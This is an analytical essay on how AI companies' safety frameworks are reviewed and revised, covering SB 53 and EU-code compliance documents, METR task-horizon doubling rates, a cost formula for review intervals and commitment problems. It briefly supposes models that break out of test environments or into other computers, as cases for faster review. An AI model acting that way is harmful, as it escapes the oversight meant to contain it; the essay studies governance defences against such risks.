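The missing techniques were the only case in which Anthropic instead changed its practice, by starting to track the gaps. It judged that all four cases had posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed both more flexible policies and better tracking of compliance. Outsiders probably learned of the three days only because Anthropic disclosed them.

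Anthropic has since dropped the six-month interval too. Version 3.4 sets a schedule only for Risk Reports, not for the tests themselves, and Anthropic has kept to that schedule so far.

### Other promised intervals

Google DeepMind has never gone a full year without publishing a new version of its framework, which is consistent with its yearly review. If the year runs from the publication of version 3.1, the next review is due by 17 April 2027.

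OpenAI counts the 12 months for its assessment from the dates SB 53 and the EU code took effect, so the first assessment for California is due by 1 January 2027. OpenAI does not promise to publish the assessment, so the public may see a result only if it leads to a material change.

OpenAI has also promised to check every six months whether its safety report on its most capable models needs an update, unless it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. This exception could apply often because OpenAI releases models frequently, though not every release is more capable than the last.

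Another exception applies when a model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for complying with the EU code and SB 53, has a narrower exception, which also requires the model's propensities (how it tends to behave) and affordances (the tools and access it has) to be unchanged. This matters for agents, because a company can make the same model more dangerous by connecting it to new tools. OpenAI partly covers this elsewhere in its document by naming new uses and integrations that materially increase risk as possible reasons for an update.

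### Why Anthropic and OpenAI keep two documents

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 both stand beside older frameworks that remain voluntary.

Anthropic says it wants the voluntary policy to focus on its most important measures against the catastrophic risks it cares about most, and that covering every legal obligation would require expanding it. Anthropic also uses "catastrophic risk" for dangers such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, while under SB 53 the term covers the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

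OpenAI similarly says that it uses the Preparedness Framework to describe its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law, and does not tie it to legal limits on computing power. In its May announcement, OpenAI said the new document applies the relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to specific regulations. The document is both OpenAI's framework under California law and a public summary of the framework it maintains for the EU.

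These are reasonable grounds for separate documents, but both companies also have a legal incentive that neither mentions in the documents. SB 53 penalizes a developer for breaking its own framework, so each precise promise in the legal document creates a liability. A cautious lawyer would therefore keep that document general, even at a company that intended to honor every voluntary promise.

METR's template, which marks which passages come from the EU code, which come from SB 53 and which are additional practices, suggests that one document could serve more than one purpose. However, METR does not consider the template sufficient to reduce risks to acceptable levels. A company that put its voluntary promises into such a document would also make them enforceable in California.

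### Whether the two documents drift apart

Gallagher calls Anthropic's arrangement a "dual-track system" and objects that the compliance document defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic follows the document, because its requirements are easy to meet.

Part of this criticism also applies to OpenAI. Its compliance document has three tiers each for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, but does not specify which safeguards a model needs at each tier. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, and the company itself decides what level is acceptable.

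But the legal documents also cover some risks that companies have dropped from their voluntary policies. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes help with nuclear and radiological weapons and some cyberattacks. Anthropic removed all of these from the scope of its voluntary policy in February 2026, but its compliance document still has to address them. OpenAI's compliance document likewise includes harmful manipulation, a risk close to the persuasion category that OpenAI dropped from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and has not published tiers for it.

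The law also applies to voluntary policies in a limited way. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company could violate that rule by secretly abandoning a safeguard described in its voluntary policy, but probably not by openly removing it, which is the change the critics object to most.

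Which document a company names as its framework can also affect enforcement. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 over GPT-5.3-Codex, it relied on the wording of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI has since named a different document as its framework under the law. In a similar dispute today, OpenAI could argue that a breach of the Preparedness Framework is not a breach of SB 53. The attorney general might answer that the law defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and that the Preparedness Framework fits that definition whatever OpenAI calls it.

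The yearly review in SB 53 applies most clearly to the compliance document, so OpenAI can meet it without revising the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI promises to keep the compliance document up to date with its policies and procedures, but it does not promise to update the Preparedness Framework when the compliance document changes.

OpenAI's compliance document defines its highest cyber tier in almost the same words as the voluntary framework's Critical threshold, which Astra met in September. For now, neither text has a cyber tier above the one Astra has reached. The EU code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, so OpenAI needs a higher cyber tier for the EU if it offers Astra there. The full framework it gives the AI Office may already have one. The legal review could thus lead OpenAI to fix a gap that remains in its voluntary framework.

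## Models of how often to review, and the schedules they favour

California requires large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year. Whether a year is too long depends on how much models change in that time. If an ability doubles every *d* months and reviews come every *T* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) between reviews. With a doubling time of four months, the factor is 2³ = 8 for annual reviews and 2^0.75, or about 1.7, for quarterly ones.

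The same factor determines how far below the dangerous level a company must set its warning level. A company that checks its models once a year would have to set the warning level at an eighth of the dangerous level to prepare before a model becomes dangerous. With quarterly checks, it could set the warning level at about 60 percent of the dangerous level.

### How fast abilities double

The four-month figure comes from METR's measurements of task length. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time the professionals took. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures difficulty, not how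 long a model can work alone.

In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the trend with 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling time depends heavily on the year the trend begins.

| Trend since | Doubling time (days) | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 | 1.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 131 | 1.6 times | 2.6 times | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 89 | 2.0 times | 4.1 times | 17 times |

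METR estimates that the length of tasks models can do has doubled every 131 days since 2023, with a margin of error of 107 to 161 days. At those rates, tasks become 5 to 11 times longer each year. If the 131-day doubling time held throughout the 599 days that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has been in force, the tasks that models can do became about 24 times longer.

In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that the doubling time on the earlier plot was four months. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations,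 its staff found none of the designs useful.

Growth may also have sped up. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's recent study of Anthropic found progress about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The study used a different index, so its result doesn't translate directly into task length. If it did, the doubling time would fall from four months to two, and task length would grow 64-fold a year instead of 8-fold.

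The doubling time is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, a bias that remains untested. In January METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

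The same proportional increase in task length can also represent different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks 2 to 30 minutes long hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

A broader criticism is that the tasks are too tidy. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. That gap alone would not affect a review schedule, since the growth factor depends only on the doubling time. But Naam also finds that from June to October, task lengths in OpenAI's data grew much more slowly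 than the extrapolations. Four months is a short record, but if the slower pace continues, annual reviews are less inadequate than the table suggests.

For safety frameworks, the most serious limit is that METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels, but a threshold for biological weapons could still require a separate doubling-time estimate.

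### The interval with the lowest cost

Rapid growth does not by itself justify constant review, because reviews cost money and attention. Let *c* be the cost of one review. Suppose the text fits the technology perfectly after each review, the mismatch then grows at a steady rate *g*, and each unit of mismatch costs *h* per month. After *T* months the mismatch is *gT*, so its average over the interval is *gT*/2. The average monthly cost is

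*c*/*T* + *hgT*/2.

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The sum is lowest where *c*/*T*² = *hg*/2, so the best interval is

*T*\* = √(2*c*/(*hg*)).

Inventory managers use the same formula to decide how often to reorder stock.

In an invented example, a review takes 40 staff days, one clause goes out of date each month, and the confusion and risk from each outdated clause are equivalent to losing 5 staff days a month. The best interval between reviews is then √(80/5) = 4 months.

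| Months between reviews | Monthly cost of reviews | Monthly cost of mismatch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 8 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| 12 | 3.3 | 30 | 33.3 |

If clauses went out of date four times as fast, the best interval would halve to two months. The table also shows that doubling or halving the best interval raises the total by only 25 percent. This is useful because nobody has measured *c*, *g* or *h* for a safety framework. Without those measurements, the formula can only illustrate how they interact.

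If mismatch is measured as the number of doublings since the last review, then *g* is 1/*d*, where *d* is the doubling time. Halving the doubling time then shortens the best interval by about 29 percent. If harm grows with ability instead of with the number of doublings, the mismatch accelerates between reviews, and the best interval is shorter than the formula gives.

Clauses also differ in how often they need revising. Revising a usage policy once a year may be about right, because every customer has to read each new version. A list of test tasks is easy to change and goes out of date quickly, so it may need revising more often.

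### Sudden jumps and weaker promises

AI abilities often improve in steps, because a new model can be much better than the last. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, compares Claude Opus 4.5, which had a time horizon of about 5 hours, with Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later and had a time horizon of about 12 hours. At a doubling time of 131 days, the horizon would have grown to only about 7.5 hours. The jump may partly be noise, since the margin of error for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. But Cotra had forecast in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, and by March she thought that forecast was much too low.

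If jumps come at random and do harm in proportion to their size, the formula still gives the right interval on average. It fails when one jump can do damage that no later review can undo. A company that reviews its framework every four months will find a random jump two months late on average and four months late at worst, and the worst case matters more than the average for a model that can break out of its test environment.

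The formula also assumes that every review improves the text. If one review in ten instead removes a promise the company should have kept, and the harm is equal to 1,200 staff days, the expected burden of a review rises from 40 to 160 staff days. The best interval in the example then doubles to eight months. Frequent review is therefore best for clauses that a company has no particular reason to weaken.

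### Promises that lose their value if a company can revise them

Revision can do harm even when each change is sensible at the time. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government can get worse results by choosing the best action at each moment than by following a rule, even if it has agreed goals and knows exactly what its actions will do.

One of their examples is a flood plain where the best outcome is that nobody builds. But once houses stand there, the government does best to protect them with dams and levees. People know this, so they build, and the government has to pay for the protection. The plain would have stayed empty if the government had refused in advance to protect any houses and people had believed it.

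Their argument needs only two periods. The government chooses policy π₁ in the first and π₂ in the second, and the public makes decision *x*₁ in the first, partly on the basis of what it expects π₂ to be. When the second period arrives, *x*₁ is already in the past. A government that chooses afresh picks the π₂ with the best results given *x*₁, and so ignores how the expectation of π₂ shaped *x*₁. The best plan includes that effect:

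(direct effect of π₂) + (effect of π₂ on *x*₁) × (value of a change in *x*₁) = 0.

The government that chooses again sets only the first term to zero. The two choices are the same only if π₂ does not affect *x*₁, or if changing *x*₁ does not affect the result.

Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that the temptation to revise commitments arises even in a society of identical households, with no greedy ruler or conflicting goals. Competitors and investors make that temptation stronger for an AI company.

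An AI company's promise to pause development resembles the refusal to build levees. If managers expect the promise to hold, they have a reason to pay for safeguards early, because safeguards cost less than a pause. If they expect the company to revise the promise once a pause becomes expensive, that reason disappears. By the time a dangerous model exists and competitors are close behind, dropping the promise may be the best remaining choice.

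Companies may still have good reasons to revise a promise. Kydland and Prescott assumed a policymaker who fully knew the effects of its actions, while AI companies writing promises in 2023 knew little about the models of 2026. A rule can also include conditions, so a company can state in advance which evidence would release it from a promise, as Anthropic now does with its conditions about competitors. Such conditions are most credible when the company writes them before it knows whether they will favor it.

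A practical way to divide a framework is by whether the company would most want to change a clause exactly when it matters. This is true of a duty to pause or to withhold a model, so such clauses need protection from revision. It is usually not true of the choice of test tasks, which needs regular updating.

### What happened to scheduled reviews elsewhere

Regulators in other fields have tried to combine stable aims with regular updating. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, call a program "planned adaptation" if the regulator commits in advance to re-evaluating a policy from scratch and gathers new evidence for the purpose. They examined 32 American federal initiatives for revising rules, mostly in health, safety and the environment, and found that only five qualified.

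Six of the rejected cases were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and McCray and colleagues could not confirm that agencies had kept any of them. Other agencies changed rules without collecting evidence, or collected it but left the rules as they were. The highway safety agency, for instance, published a series of studies on how well its past rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case in which it had used the studies to adjust a rule.

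Air quality has the fullest record. In 1977 Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency to review its health standards for common air pollutants every five years. Agency scientists summarize the evidence on a pollutant, and an outside committee checks the summary before policy officials consider a new standard. The reviews often ran late, and the agency started several only after lawsuits led to court orders. Yet by 2009 it had completed reviews for six pollutants and both tightened and relaxed standards as a result.

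The reviews also changed what the agency measured. Its early standard for particles in the air covered visible black smoke. After studies linked smaller particles more strongly to illness, the agency moved to particles under 10 micrometers across and later added a limit for those under 2.5. Meanwhile, Congress paid for ten years of research to inform the coming reviews. An AI developer could likewise schedule research on better tests before each review, so that reviewers have new results to consider.

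The American reviews are a better guide to how to organize a review than to how often to hold one. McCray and colleagues suggest that five years may even be too short for air standards, given the pace of the science. But an AI ability that doubled every four months would grow about 33,000-fold in five years.

Frequent changes also burden those who must follow the rules. *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* summarizes a 2016 conference where this burden was one of the two main issues. Officials told McCray and colleagues that their budgets barely covered writing new rules, let alone re-examining old ones.

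### Four designs and one capability jump

In a hypothetical case for comparing schedules, a company's framework requires it to isolate dangerous models only after release. On 10 March, a model still in testing becomes able to break into other computers, so the company needs to extend the rule to testing. A full review takes 60 days, and annual reviews begin on 1 January. In the layered design, the main text is stable, but staff review annexes on tests and safeguards at the start of each quarter and can amend one in 15 days.

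| Design | Days until the rule changes if tests reveal the jump | Days if only a full review would find it |
|---|---|---|
| Annual calendar review | 357 | 357 |
| Triggered review | 60 | No fixed limit |
| Calendar and triggered reviews | 60 | 357 |
| Stable aims with quarterly annexes | 37 | 357 |

The annual review is much too slow for this jump, but it limits how long a problem can go unnoticed. Outsiders can also see when a company misses a review date.

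A triggered review is faster but depends on someone recognizing the trigger, and the company whose plans the review would disrupt usually decides whether the trigger has been met. Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research is an example. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's study that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Anthropic announced four days later that it had reached the same conclusion. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study and had not seen the full version. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Other readers therefore could not fully check whether the threshold had been met.

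American aviation avoids part of this problem. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident and is independent of the agency that certifies aircraft. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1975, after cargo doors on some DC-10s failed in flight. The board also studies near misses. According to a report cited by McCray and colleagues, the responsible authorities had implemented over 80 percent of the board's more than 10,000 recommendations. An AI equivalent would need to be able to begin investigating an incident without the developer's agreement.

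Combining calendar and triggered reviews gives the better result in each column of the table and adds work only when a trigger applies. A company can offset some of that work by restarting the 12-month period after a full triggered review.

The layered design works best when the problem is in an annex. If the jump called for a change in the main text, the company would again have to wait until January. The division between main text and annexes also needs oversight, because a company could leave an aim such as "keep catastrophic risk low" unchanged for years while redefining "low" in an annex. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a partial example of this design.

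The strongest combination is an annual review of everything, quarterly reviews of the annexes, and triggers that apply to both. In the invented case, a trigger for the annexes would cut the delay from 37 days to 15. The trigger should also require the company to suspend the risky work until the new rule is ready, because even 15 days is a long time for a model that can break into other computers.

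### Quick to tighten, slow to loosen

None of these schedules stops a company from using a review to escape a promise. One remedy is to let a company tighten a safeguard at once but require it to announce any loosening 90 days ahead, publish its reasons and let an outside body comment.

The delay matters because Anthropic and OpenAI both release models more often than every 90 days on average, so neither could normally drop a safeguard in time for its next model. The people deciding would be judging a rule for later models, which is closer to the position Kydland and Prescott would want them to choose from.

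If such a rule had made Anthropic wait 90 days after announcing its policy rewrite on 24 February 2026, the old threshold for automated research would have applied until 25 May, and so to Claude Mythos Preview in April. The practical difference might have been small, because Anthropic published a risk report on that model anyway, but the rule could have made the report mandatory.

The proposal has serious problems because many changes, such as Anthropic's new threshold for biological and chemical weapons, are neither purely stricter nor purely looser. If the slow rule covers mixed changes, it delays improvements, but if it doesn't, a company can avoid the rule by adding a small new duty whenever it removes a safeguard. Splitting an amendment into separate parts helps only when the parts can stand alone.

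Rules that make tightening easier than loosening could also preserve mistakes. The air quality reviews relaxed some standards and tightened others, and a system that makes only tightening easy will accumulate safeguards that no longer do any good. A looser rule is sometimes also safer, for instance when defenders urgently need a restricted model to repair software. An outside body could be allowed to shorten the wait in such cases.

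A bigger concern is that companies may never promise a safeguard they know they cannot easily withdraw, or may word it so vaguely that no later change counts as loosening. Temporary safeguards would reduce this risk. A company could adopt a strict rule that lapses after six months unless renewed. But a rule that lapses by default is easy to abandon quietly, so the expiry date would have to be public from the start.

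Finally, a company that writes its own waiting period can delete it. To prevent this, the waiting period would have to apply to changes to itself, and someone outside would have to enforce it. In the most prominent programs that McCray and colleagues found, the push for regular reconsideration came from outside the agencies. Congress, for example, put the five-year reviews into the air quality law.
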